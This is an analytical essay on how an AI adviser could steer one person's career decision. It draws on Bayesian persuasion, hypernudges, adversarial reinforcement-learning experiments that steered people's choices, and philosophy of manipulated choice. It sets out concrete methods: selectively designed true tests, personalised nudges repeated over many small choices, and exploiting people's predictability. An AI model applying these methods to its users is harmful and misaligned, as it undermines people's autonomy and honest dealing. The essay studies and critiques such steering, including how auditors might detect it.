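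The persuaders in these experiments were strangers who had only one topic, a text box and about a quarter of an hour. A mind that had lived alongside Ana for years could wait for the right evening, drop the subject when she got annoyed, and bring it up again in the spring. If it also managed her calendar and job search, it could decide which offers she saw first and which ones she would have to turn down by a deadline. None of the experiments combined persuasion with this kind of choice architecture.

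They also measured influence in only one direction, by comparing an AI that argued for a proposal with one that talked about something else. Steering power covers both directions, so researchers would also have to let the same AI argue against the proposal to measure it. If the digital mind could just as easily have persuaded Ana to keep diving until she was seventy, it has more power over her decision than her resignation alone would suggest.

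## Steering people with true information alone

A persuader who never lies or hides a result can still change what people do by choosing what to investigate and how. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much such a persuader can influence a listener who reasons perfectly. Frey and Ethayarajh treat this model as a formal account of nudging because the persuader changes only the listener's beliefs, not her options or their payoffs.

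### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50 percent likely. Both initially think guilt is 30 percent likely. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report whatever he finds. The judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

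If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone. If his investigation always finds the truth, she convicts 30 percent of defendants. He does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in every seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Incriminating result | Clearing result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

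Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so when the judge sees an incriminating result, she correctly concludes that guilt is 50 percent likely and convicts. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The evidence does not make her decisions more accurate overall. If she had heard nothing and acquitted everyone, she would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, she is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, which is also 70.

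The prosecutor can't do better than 60 percent, because evidence can't shift a perfect reasoner's beliefs in one direction on average. Some results will make the judge more confident of guilt and others less, but her average belief across all the results she might see has to equal the 30 percent she started with. She convicts only if her belief is at least 50 percent. If she convicts in a share *q* of cases, those cases contribute at least *q* × 50 percent to the average, so *q* can't be more than 30/50, or 60 percent. In general, a persuader's highest possible success rate is the listener's starting belief divided by the belief at which she acts. If she already believes enough to act, the persuader only has to keep quiet. The prosecutor reaches the 60 percent limit by leaving the judge exactly 50 percent sure of guilt when she convicts and certain of innocence when she acquits.

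A persuader who wanted acquittals could get one every time by ordering no investigation. So whoever designs the investigation can change how often this judge acquits by up to 60 percentage points without making a false statement.

### Ana's scan

Suppose Ana would leave her job if she thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that diving was permanently damaging her joints, and she currently puts the chance at 30 percent. The digital mind wants her to leave whether or not diving is damaging them. It books a scan that never misses damage but also gives a positive result for three in seven healthy divers. It tells her these error rates and passes on the result, whatever it is.

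Out of 100 divers like Ana, 60 get a positive result and resign, and 30 of those are healthy. The other 40 learn for certain that their joints are fine. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells some customers that a car isn't for them, which makes the remaining customers more willing to buy. Similarly, the mind makes a positive result more alarming by telling 40 healthy divers the truth. Selecting truths like this certainly steers people, though philosophers disagree about whether it is manipulation.

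The rule also limits what a persuader can do with true information. To get 95 of the 100 divers to resign, the mind would need divers who would leave at about 32 percent confidence, and people that close to leaving are hardly committed. If Ana already accepts the risk to her joints, no scan will move her. But her decision to stay also depends on many other things she is unsure about, such as whether she would enjoy rescue work or how much her absences upset her children. A mind that knew her well could look for the question on which her current belief was closest, in proportion, to the belief that would make her leave.

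A mind that means well may tell Ana more than a prosecutor would, depending on what it wants. If it wants her choice to fit the facts about her joints, it will book the most accurate scan. If it wants her off the boat whatever the scan shows, it has the same reasons as the prosecutor to be vague. Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that bringing a persuader's aims closer to the listener's can make the persuader less informative, because the listener needs less evidence before she does what the persuader wants.

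*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) replaces the prosecutor with an AI that knows the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. A person has to guess the answers, and the AI wants them to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the questions are unrelated, the person does no better on average than with no AI at all. If the answers are related, the AI's messages can raise the expected number of correct guesses, but never by more than 50 percent. Yachbes and Tardos constructed a case where the gain is about 26 percent. They had a misaligned AI in mind, but the same results apply to a benevolent AI that has already decided what people should do.

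### What knowing each person adds

Now suppose the mind is advising many divers about one fact that affects them all, such as whether their company's new breathing equipment damages the lungs. They all think there is a 30 percent chance that it does. Half would resign if they were 40 percent sure, and the other half only if they were 80 percent sure.

If the mind knows which group each diver is in and talks to each one privately, it can apply the rule to each group separately. It gets 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent, of the first group to resign, and 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent, of the second. The average is just over 56 percent.

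If the mind has to make one public announcement, everyone ends up with the same belief. Nobody resigns when that belief is below 40 percent, half resign when it is between 40 and 80, and everyone resigns when it is 80 or higher. The share who resign is therefore never more than 1.25 times the belief, a limit it reaches at exactly 40 and 80 percent. Since the belief has to average 30 percent, the share who resign averages at most 1.25 × 30, or 37.5 percent. The mind can reach this figure by making everyone 40 percent sure three-quarters of the time, so that half resign, or 80 percent sure three-eighths of the time, so that all do.

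By knowing each diver and talking to them separately, the mind gets 1.5 times as many to resign. It needs both advantages. If it talked to divers privately but couldn't tell the two kinds apart, it could do no better than with a public message, which gets at most 37.5 percent to resign. If it could tell them apart but they shared everything they heard, its private messages would together amount to one public message, and the same limit would apply. Divers can therefore partly protect themselves by sharing what they are told. Personalisation produced much smaller gains in the experiments on AI persuasion, but the models there lacked information about how much evidence it would take to change each person's mind.

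Private messages may also be easier to design. Yachbes and Tardos cite work by Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu on persuading many people at once. Dughmi and Xu found broadly efficient methods for designing private messages, but even a nearly optimal public message can be very hard to compute.

### Commitment, suspicion and imperfect reasoners

These figures assume that the persuader commits beforehand to a rule for what it will find out and report. They also assume that the listeners know the rule, reason perfectly and can't investigate for themselves.

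Commitment is realistic in some settings. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of drug trials, which researchers must register before they enrol anyone. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer commits in a similar way by fixing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, before releasing it. But that doesn't tell users what the rule is, and Ana couldn't work it out from the weights.

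A persuader who can't commit in advance to what it will disclose will do no better against a perfect reasoner than one who can, and may do worse. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a persuader who runs one public test and can then secretly run more, reporting only the results it likes. If the listener is unsure how many extra tests the persuader could have run, she may suspect that it is hiding something and discount what it tells her.

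Such suspicion wouldn't protect the judge, because the prosecutor has nothing to gain from further tests once she is ready to convict, and no test will help him once she is certain of innocence. Suspicion could help Ana if she had a third option, such as diving part-time. After a scan that persuaded her to cut her hours, the mind would still have a motive to run more scans and mention only the bad ones. Ana would realise this and might hesitate even to cut her hours.

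A persuader can have much more power over people who don't reason perfectly. Someone who forgets that a persuader chose which facts to mention, and treats them as a fair sample, can end up far more convinced than the full evidence would justify. The 60 percent limit doesn't apply to that person. Neither does the model's other guarantee, that information never leaves a perfect reasoner worse off on average than no information would. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason.

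### Rival informants

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney to the trial. Both lawyers can order any investigation, and neither can remove information the other has supplied. The only stable outcome is that the judge learns the whole truth and convicts just the 30 percent who are guilty. If the prosecutor left her 50 percent sure of guilt, the defence would gain by revealing the whole truth, because half of those defendants would go free. If she were unsure but inclined to acquit, the prosecutor would gain by revealing more. One of the lawyers therefore always has a reason to continue until she is certain.

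In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye compared one persuader with two in a laboratory. Lone persuaders used noisy evidence, much as the theory predicts, and their listeners followed their suggestions. Two competing persuaders who spoke in turn revealed more information in total.

If Ana's company had its own AI with the goal of keeping her diving, that AI could respond to a positive result by offering her the accurate scan. The 30 healthy divers would then keep their jobs.

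This works because the two sides want opposite things. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the court has to decide whether the CIA got the confession by torture. Both lawyers would rather keep the CIA's methods secret from terrorist groups. The more they care about this, the less they may reveal, and if they care enough, neither reveals anything. Several benevolent minds that all want Ana to stop diving would be in a similar position. They could tell her everything, but none would gain by being the first to do so.

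Collina and colleagues give a more hopeful condition, which doesn't require opposed advisers. They imagine a doctor who consults several AI models, each of which aims for good treatment for the patient but also favours its maker's drugs. The biases cancel out, so an average of the models' aims matches the doctor's own, and competition can serve her about as well as a perfectly aligned model would. The general condition is that some weighted mix of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's. Collina and colleagues found encouraging survey evidence that a mix of language models' answers matched people's opinions better than any single model's did. But if every available adviser gives more weight to safety, relative to the joy of diving, than Ana does, competition guarantees her nothing, because every mix of those advisers does the same.

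Competition also draws out less information when each informant can speak only about its own offer. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that such informants reveal more as their number grows, but reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many. If the diving company described only diving and the rescue service only rescue work, Ana could hear from both and still not learn everything about either.

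Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the listener can take in everything effortlessly, so nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages. That assumption is doubtful when AI systems do the persuading, because in the persuasion experiments they won largely by making more claims than people could check. A digital mind could tell Ana forty true things about joints while the company's AI was trying to tell her about the better scan.

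### The listener's own questions

Ana could also investigate the matter herself. When the judge convicts after the investigation that best serves the prosecutor, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little more information would be valuable to her. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková and Montes (2021) study a listener who can investigate further after hearing the persuader, though doing so takes time or money. They show that the persuader does best by telling her just enough that she chooses not to investigate.

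Suppose Ana would get a second opinion after a positive result unless she was at least 75 percent sure that her joints were damaged. The mind then has to book a better scan to keep her from seeking one. By the same rule, 0.3/0.75, or 40 percent, of divers like her resign instead of 60 percent. Of every 100 divers, 30 leave with damaged joints and 10 leave with healthy ones, so 90 make the choice that fits the facts, compared with 70 before. The possibility of a second opinion is enough to produce this improvement, even though none of the divers gets one.

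Matysková and Montes find that access to further information benefits the listener when there are two possible states of the world and two options, as here. With more options, that access can leave the listener worse off. If the mind wanted Ana to dive a little less, but feared that clear bad news would make her quit altogether, it might keep its findings vague. The easier it was for her to investigate, the vaguer it might make them, since a more precise result could prompt her to look further.

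People are also less likely to check what a persuader leaves out. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) treats second opinions and verification as responses to a message, so a persuader who says nothing prompts neither. Ana may get a second opinion on a scan, but she is less likely to seek one on a risk that nobody has mentioned. Her questions also protect her less if she puts them to the same mind. An honest mind would tell her whether a more accurate scan exists if she asked, but she would have to think of asking.

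## How predicting each person strengthens a nudge

The calculation about divers and their breathing equipment assumed that the digital mind knew how sure each diver would have to be before resigning. Ana may not know this about herself, so the mind couldn't rely on asking her. It could find out by trying a nudge, watching how she reacts, and slightly changing the next one.

### Nudges that adjust to one person

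A nudger of this kind builds a model of the person, uses it to choose a presentation, observes the response, corrects the model and repeats the process. Suppose the mind guesses that Ana worries most about her children, and mentions a school play she will miss while at sea. She changes the subject. The mind concludes that guilt doesn't work well on her, and a week later it tells her about a diver who now trains rescue crews. She asks two questions about the pay, so the mind talks about money in their next conversation.

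Yeung (2016) coined the name for such nudges in *‘Hypernudge’*. Yeung compares a speed hump with the directions in Google Maps. Neither forces a driver to do anything, but the hump slows every vehicle, even ambulances, while Google Maps fits its directions to one car and works out a new route if the driver ignores a turn. According to Yeung, a hypernudge adjusts to the person's behaviour and to trends across the population, and it sends data back to its designer, who can use it for other purposes. The population data would matter a lot for Ana, because the mind could learn from thousands of other divers what it has no chance to learn from her.

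Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, notes that personalised nudges can be simple. Some American schools text students about applying for financial aid, and a short script picks the message according to whether the student has started, half-finished or completed the form. Mills doesn't count this as a hypernudge, which he defines as a *system* of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback. By this definition, a year of conversations like the one about the school play is a hypernudge, though the single remark isn't.

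This definition changes what refusing involves. A speed hump "does not chase the driver down the road", as Mills puts it, but a driver who ignores Google Maps gets another instruction straight away. In Mills's model, the nudging stops only when the person accepts what the system is steering them toward or leaves the system altogether. Leaving Google Maps is easy, but Ana would give up much more by leaving a digital mind that also runs her calendar and keeps her company.

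This arrangement favours the nudger even if each nudge is weak. If Ana had a 5 percent chance of agreeing to resign each time the subject came up, and it came up every week, she would have a 93 percent chance of agreeing at least once within a year. That figure assumes each week's outcome is independent of the others, so it is too high for people with settled views, who tend to refuse for the same reason every time. But it also leaves out what the mind learns from her refusals, which could make later nudges more effective.

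Mills adds that hypernudges are hard for people to understand and subject them to constant experiments. Even a benevolent mind that wants to know what works best on Ana has to try some approaches it isn't sure about, and it can only try them on her or on people like her.

### What accurate prediction is worth

In symbols, a nudger's steering power over a choice is:

*S* = max *p*(*m*) − min *p*(*m*)

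Here *m* is any presentation the nudger could use without removing an option, and *p*(*m*) is the probability that the person makes the choice after that presentation. A nudger can reach these extremes only if it can predict which presentations will produce them.

Suppose Ana is evenly split about whether to take a course in rescue diving, and the mind has 20 ways of bringing it up. Their effects on her chance of enrolling are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the mind picks one at random, it gains nothing on average. If it knows all the effects exactly, it can pick the best one, which is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 18.7 points.

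In practice the mind has only predictions. Let *r* be the correlation between the predicted and true effects, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect. The presentation that looks best does so partly because it is good and partly because the mind has overrated it. On average, its true effect is only *r* times as many standard deviations above the mean as its predicted effect, so the expected gain is 18.7*r* points. The mind could also pick the presentation that looks worst and put Ana off the course by the same amount, so its steering power is twice the gain.

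| Correlation *r* | Average gain | Steering power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| 0.6 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| 0.9 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 1 | 18.7 | 37.3 |

These figures depend on the effects being normal and independent. If the 20 presentations were really five ideas in slightly different words, the gain would be only about 11.6*r*. A thousand independent presentations would raise the gain to 32.4*r*, less than twice the gain from 20, whereas raising the nudger's accuracy from 0.3 to 0.9 would triple it. The example also assumes that Ana's chance of resigning is near the middle, where it can easily move either way. If it were 2 percent, no presentation could lower it by 10 points, and few would be likely to raise it by that much.

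Some of the gain doesn't require knowing Ana. Suppose half of the variance in the effects comes from some presentations being better for everybody, and half from differences between people. A nudger who knew only what works on the average diver would then have an *r* of about 0.71 for Ana and would gain 13.2 points. Knowing her perfectly would add only another 5.5 points. This may partly explain why personalisation added so little in the experiments on political persuasion. Arguments with plenty of facts worked on most people, which left less for personal knowledge to improve.

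### Small advantages over many choices

Few people end a career in one decision. Ana might first decide whether to take the course, then whether to spend a week at the rescue station, then whether to sign up for the winter season. Suppose she faces ten such choices, is equally likely to go either way on each, and will drift out of diving if she chooses what the mind wants at least six times. Left alone, she has a 38 percent chance of drifting out. If the mind can make her 70 percent likely to choose what it wants each time, that chance rises to 85 percent.

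With the gains from the table, the chance would be 52 percent for a mind whose predictions correlate 0.3 with the truth and 79 percent for one at 0.9. But a weak predictor can compensate by steering more choices. If the mind needed more than half of 100 50/50 choices to go its way, its chance would be 46 percent without nudging, and a gain of only 5.6 points on each choice would raise that to about 85 percent.

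This calculation treats the choices as independent, but real choices affect each other. Someone who has taken the rescue course is probably more willing to visit the rescue station, which helps the mind. But Ana may notice after the fifth suggestion that they all point the same way, and become harder to persuade on the rest.

### Steering people in a simple game

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a complete loop of this kind and tested it on people. In their main experiment, people chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. After each choice they saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, a program decided whether each square would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the 100 rounds, and it was designed to make people choose one of the squares, the target,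 as often as possible.

Training the program on real people would have taken far too many games, so the researchers first built a model of a human player. Using the choices of 484 people who had played without such a program working against them, they trained a neural network to predict each next choice from what the person had picked and won so far. The network had only 10 units, as Dezfouli and colleagues note in a supplement. They then trained a second network, the adversary, against this model, rewarding it every time the model chose the target. Finally, the adversary played against 157 new people, while the first network kept track of each person's history so that the adversary could respond to it.

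These people chose the target 70 percent of the time on average, though both squares held the same number of rewards. Simulated games show how the adversary steered players. It began with a run of rewards on the target, and once the player had settled there, it assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when the player was unlikely to pick that square and so wouldn't see them. If the player did try the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated player usually returned to the target after an unrewarded try elsewhere. The adversary put rewards on the other square just after each of these tries, when the player had already gone back.

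The program never lied about a result. People who judged by experience would have concluded that the target gave better rewards, and for them it usually did. The squares differed only in position, so the adversary could presumably have steered people to the other one just as well. If so, it could raise the chance that a typical person chose a given square from about 30 percent to about 70 percent. That 40-point difference is about as large as the effect of the pension default, even though people had to make an active choice every time.

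Dezfouli and colleagues also tested an adversary that had no information about how each person was responding. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, and the adversary could only change when the rare symbols appeared. Its 139 players made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the result shows that a nudger can gain something from a general model of people even if it never observes the person it is nudging.

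A third experiment involved steering toward a good end. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could entrust any part of it to the program. The experimenters tripled that part, and the program decided how much to give back. One version, trained to earn as much as possible for itself, repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then repaid less and less, and gave nothing back in the last round.

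The researchers trained another version to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and tested it on 155 people. Like the selfish version, it made high repayments early on, because it could even out the totals only if people entrusted enough money to it. Later it repaid in proportion to what they invested. The gap in earnings was smaller than with either the selfish version or random repayments. So the same method can serve a kind purpose, using some of the same tactics. But the researchers chose fairness as the goal without asking the investors whether they shared it.

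### Models and intuitions in competition

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) had announced the contest that used the two-squares game a year earlier, in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. Choice engineering is their term for shaping choices with quantitative models instead of rules of thumb. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance, too many to test on people, but someone with a good model of the player can search them by computer.

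In their simulations, the player was a simple learning formula that gradually comes to prefer whichever option has rewarded it most. A rule of thumb, putting all the target's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last, led this player to choose the target 55 percent of the time. A schedule designed with the correct model of the player raised that to 64 percent, and one that also adapted to the player's choices raised it to 70. Schedules designed for the wrong model did worse than the rule of thumb, at 53 percent without adaptation and 52 with it, so adapting didn't help a nudger that misunderstood the player. Dezfouli and colleagues also found that adversaries had little effect on players they weren't designed for. Their adversary for humans moved the simple formula to only 55 percent, and an adversary trained on the formula moved their model of humans to only 58.

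In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein concluded that choice engineering was the most successful approach in the contest, which tested the entries on 3,521 people. But in *Behind RaCaS*, the winners of the adaptive track report that their entry, which was based on a psychological hunch, beat every other design with a score of 69.8 percent. The two accounts are consistent if the 2025 paper's conclusion concerns schedules fixed in advance. Among those, an intuitive design by the same entrants scored about 64 percent, which was not significantly different from the winner's score.

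The entrants got their idea from watching colleagues play the game and hearing them remark that they had worked out its logic. So they made the target's rewards arrive in a pattern that people could learn, with gaps that grew longer the more they committed to it. When someone switched to the other option, the pattern became unpredictable for a while. People seemed to like understanding the pattern, and this drew them to the target even though it offered no more rewards than the other option.

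A design based on an intuitive idea about people in general therefore did about as well as the network that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on hundreds of games. Both designs responded to each player's choices, which seems to have added around six points over the best fixed schedules. But the fixed schedules had already gained 14 points over an even split without using any information about the individual, so in this game, at least, most of the steering came from understanding people in general.

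### Spotting the steering

In *Attractor Inversion* (ICML 2026), George, Iyer and colleagues looked for traces that such steering leaves in people's behaviour. They fitted an even smaller network, with four units, to people's choices and worked out where a person's preference would settle if an option repeatedly gave no reward. It would settle slightly against that option without an adversary (−0.24 on their scale), but clearly in favour of it with one (+1.11). They conclude that the adversary changes a person's general tendencies, not just their choices in individual rounds. They propose that auditors fit such a network to each user's records and look for people whose tendencies have drifted outside the natural range.

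Behaviour recorded before any steering began partly predicted who would be easy to steer, with a correlation of magnitude 0.60. About 36 percent of people resisted, and they had been nearly indifferent to begin with. An auditor could use this prediction to warn people at risk, and a nudger could just as easily use it to decide whom to approach.

An auditor needs a record of how people behave when nobody is steering them. Researchers can get one for a game with two squares, but if Ana has been talking to the digital mind since she was twenty, there may be no such record of her views on diving. The auditor would then have to compare her with divers who don't have an adviser like hers.

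### How predictable individuals are

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on predicting people's reactions to AI advice. In the study, 1,035 people asked an AI system for advice on everyday matters, such as whether to start investing. In most conversations, the system had a hidden aim, sometimes harmful and sometimes kind. People rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers gave four language models the transcript and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second.

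The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, which is much better than chance but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, and the models' typical error was 20 to 22 points, so the models did little better than guessing the average change for everyone. Adding people's demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference. For the best model, the correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453.

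In the example with 20 presentations, an *r* of 0.4 would be worth 7.5 points. But the two correlations measure different things, because a nudger has to predict before the conversation which of several approaches will work best on one person, whereas these models had already read how the person responded. So 0.4 looks too high for the systems in the study. It is probably too low for a digital mind, because the researchers used older models with no special training for the task and gave them only a questionnaire and one short chat from each person.

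Kind steering was also the hardest to predict. The correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34 when the adviser had a profile of the person and a kind aim. The best model reached 0.54 when the adviser had a profile and a harmful aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that blunter tactics have more predictable effects. If so, a mind that is gentle with Ana is less able to predict what she will do.

A digital mind would have far more information about a person than a questionnaire provides. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Mickens (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to draw conclusions about people from the data that phone apps collect, which can include photos, messages and calendars. The system made invasive inferences about the 465 people who installed it, though it saw only part of their data. A digital mind can also ask people for information directly.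 In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute in which 16,000 people played games of deception with AI systems. The players had an incentive to withhold information from a partner if it was an AI, but Gausen describes the systems as superhuman at getting secrets out of them.

However, a nudger could know facts about someone, and even be able to imitate them, without knowing what will change their mind. *Who are you?* (2026) sets out a demanding test for an AI copy of a particular person. One man's friends, who aren't told beforehand that an AI is involved, exchange messages with him and with an AI built to imitate him. A copy could fool every friend by giving answers that he might well have given. To steer him, a nudger would have to know which of several plausible answers he *would* give, and how his answer would change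 if the nudger worded the question differently.

People's choices are also noisy, so a nudger learns slowly from any one person. Suppose Ana has a 50 percent chance of saying yes to one presentation and a 60 percent chance of saying yes to another. By the usual statistical standards, a nudger would need to try each one nearly 400 times to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. That is possible in a game with hundreds of rounds or on a website that someone opens every hour, but people rarely make large decisions such as whether to give up a career. For those, the nudger has to rely on what it knows about other people and on Ana's smaller choices, and its predictions will be only as good as those comparisons.

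### When influence becomes control

It is reasonable to say that a nudger controls an outcome if the nudger could cause or prevent it almost every time, whatever the person wanted beforehand and even if the person resisted. That means a steering power of perhaps 90 points or more, though any exact threshold is arbitrary.

By this standard, the adversary in the game of squares did not control any single choice, since people went against it 30 percent of the time. But if every player had a 70 percent chance of choosing the target in each round, the target would win a majority of the 100 rounds more than 99.9 percent of the time. The adversary would then almost completely control which square won the majority, even though it only moderately influenced each click. Real players varied, and some resisted, so its actual control over the majority was weaker.

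Yeung notes that one change to a hypernudge on Facebook can affect millions of people. A nudger who raises a million people's chance of making some choice by 5.6 percentage points controls hardly any of them, but can be confident that about 56,000 more people will make it. A mind could decide how many divers there will be in ten years without being able to decide whether a particular person will be one of them.

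Control in this sense needn't involve any trick, or even much skill. Suppose the mind has the only copy of a report showing that Ana's breathing equipment is about to fail. She will stay ashore if it tells her and dive if it doesn't, so it controls the outcome with a single true sentence. It would lose that control if she were going to read the same report in the newspaper before her next dive. Steering power therefore depends on what else reaches the person. A mind that also selected Ana's news and answered her questions would have more of it than an equally eloquent mind that only talked to her occasionally.

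No experiment so far has shifted a decision that people care about deeply by anything close to 90 points. The large effects come from games that gave people little reason to prefer either option, and predictions of real changes in belief are still poor. Ana's firm view about diving protects her much better than a player's view about squares protects the player. But the mind has had years of practice with her smaller choices, and enough of those can lead her to leave the boat even if it never persuades her in the one conversation about resigning, which it has had little chance to practise.

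## Whether a predicted and arranged choice is still one's own

Suppose the digital mind foresaw that Ana would enjoy training rescue divers, arranged for her to run into an old colleague who does it, and mentioned the course just as her contract was ending. She thought it over and resigned. Nobody lied to her, and she did what she judged best, which was also what the mind had planned.

To tell whether a choice is still a person's own, we need to distinguish between predicting it, arranging circumstances in which the person will make it, and standing ready to intervene if they don't.

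Predicting someone's choice is harmless by itself. In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd imagines someone who has known his partner for 25 years and knows she is about to order vanilla ice cream. She could still order chocolate. If the mind had only written down "Ana will resign in March" and locked the note in a drawer, Ana would have deliberated in the same way and reached the same decision. A prediction threatens her control over her life only when someone uses it, most obviously to decide what happens to her next.

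### A God who picks the circumstances

Theologians have argued about this use of prediction for more than four centuries. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, wanted to hold both that God plans everything that happens and that people act freely. His solution, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* describes it, was that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. God doesn't make these facts true and cannot change them, but knows them before creating anything, and so can choose whom to create and which situations to put them in.

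*Grace*, a theological text from the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, illustrates the idea with two of Jesus's disciples. God put Peter in circumstances where he would accept the grace he was offered, and Judas in circumstances where he would not. The grace Judas refused was no weaker than the grace Peter accepted.

Adams (1991) points out that God cannot use this method to get an action from someone in circumstances where that person wouldn't do it. Molina's followers disagree about how much this limit matters. Francisco Suárez thought it "incredible" that God could fail to obtain just about any free act, while Alvin Plantinga's reply to the problem of evil relies on the possibility that God could not get people to behave perfectly. The answer depends on how much people's choices vary with their circumstances, which also determines how much a digital mind could steer them.

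Critics such as William Hasker and Nick Trakakis object that Molina's God manipulates people and so takes away their freedom. *Modest Molinism* (Bergmann 2024) examines Dean Zimmerman's stronger version of this charge. Suppose a person would do one thing if some specks of dust before the Big Bang lay in one pattern, and something else if they lay in another. Zimmerman argues that Molina's followers must accept that God might be able to control everything anyone could ever do by arranging such dust. He is tempted to say that being free *means* not being under someone else's complete control, but admits, "I do not see how to prove this."

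Thomas Flint, who defends Molina, replies that Zimmerman gives no argument that such control is incompatible with freedom. In Flint's view, a person who freely does something in a given situation could have refused, and if they had, what God relied on would have been false. Bergmann agrees and adds that the dust can be dismissed, because circumstances affect what people freely do only by affecting their minds. His example is a man in the Gospel of Luke who gives up his donkey when the disciples tell him, "The Lord has need of it." Jesus seems to have known that these words would work, yet the man seems to act freely.

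Flint may well be right that the donkey's owner could have refused. But if Molina is right, the owner and God both control what happens to the donkey. The owner decides whether to hand it over, and God chooses which decision he will make by choosing what he hears. The owner's power to refuse doesn't remove God's control, and someone who wants to run their own life has reason to care both about being able to refuse and about whether someone else controls their choice.

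Bergmann thinks God's control is good, partly because a creator has a special relationship to his creatures and partly because a perfect being would never take control too far, as he grants well-meaning parents sometimes do. A digital mind didn't create Ana and can be wrong about what is good for her, so this justification doesn't apply to it, even if Flint's defence of her freedom does.

### Diana, Ernie and Professor Plum

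Philosophers who don't believe in Molina's God also use cases of planned choices to argue about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists hold that people could still act freely, or be morally responsible for what they do, if determinism were true. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys the main cases against compatibilism.

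In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She calculates that a particular zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about, so she creates the zygote. Ernie grows up rational and self-controlled. Thirty years later he considers what to do, judges it best to do what Diana planned, and does it. The argument has two premises:

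1. Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't responsible for what he does.
2. Ernie doesn't differ in any relevant way from ordinary people in a deterministic universe, whose actions also follow from events before they were born.

If both are true, nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion through four cases in which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons:

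1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes his reasoning selfish enough that he decides to kill.
2. The manipulators programmed Plum in advance to reason this way.
3. Plum picked up the same selfish habits from the society he grew up in.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and nobody has manipulated him.

Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects responsibility. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either.

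We can learn something about Ana from these cases without settling whether determinism is true. Diana and the digital mind both plan what someone else will choose, and compatibilists' replies on Ernie's behalf are also the best defence of what the mind has done.

### Whether a person's own reasons are enough

One compatibilist reply is that a choice is free if it responds to the person's own reasons. Harry Frankfurt held that it makes no difference how people came to have those reasons. On this view, Ernie's action is his own, and so is Ana's resignation.

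Mele tests this with Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, sees that the desire fits all her values, and kills him. Chuck is responsible for his murders, partly because he worked at becoming cruel, but most people will find it hard to blame Sally. Mele also reverses the case by giving Chuck kind values overnight. Chuck then does charitable things he would never have considered before, and many people would say he deserves no credit for them.

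The reversed case is closer to what a benevolent mind might do. If the digital mind replaced Ana's love of diving with a love of safety overnight, her resignation the next morning would fit her reasons perfectly, but it would be absurd to say she was running her own life.

Some compatibilists therefore say that people are not responsible when a change bypasses their ability to evaluate it. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) goes further, arguing that manipulation as direct as the button undermines Plum's ability to act intentionally at all. If so, the button case differs from the other three, and Pereboom's argument fails at the first step.

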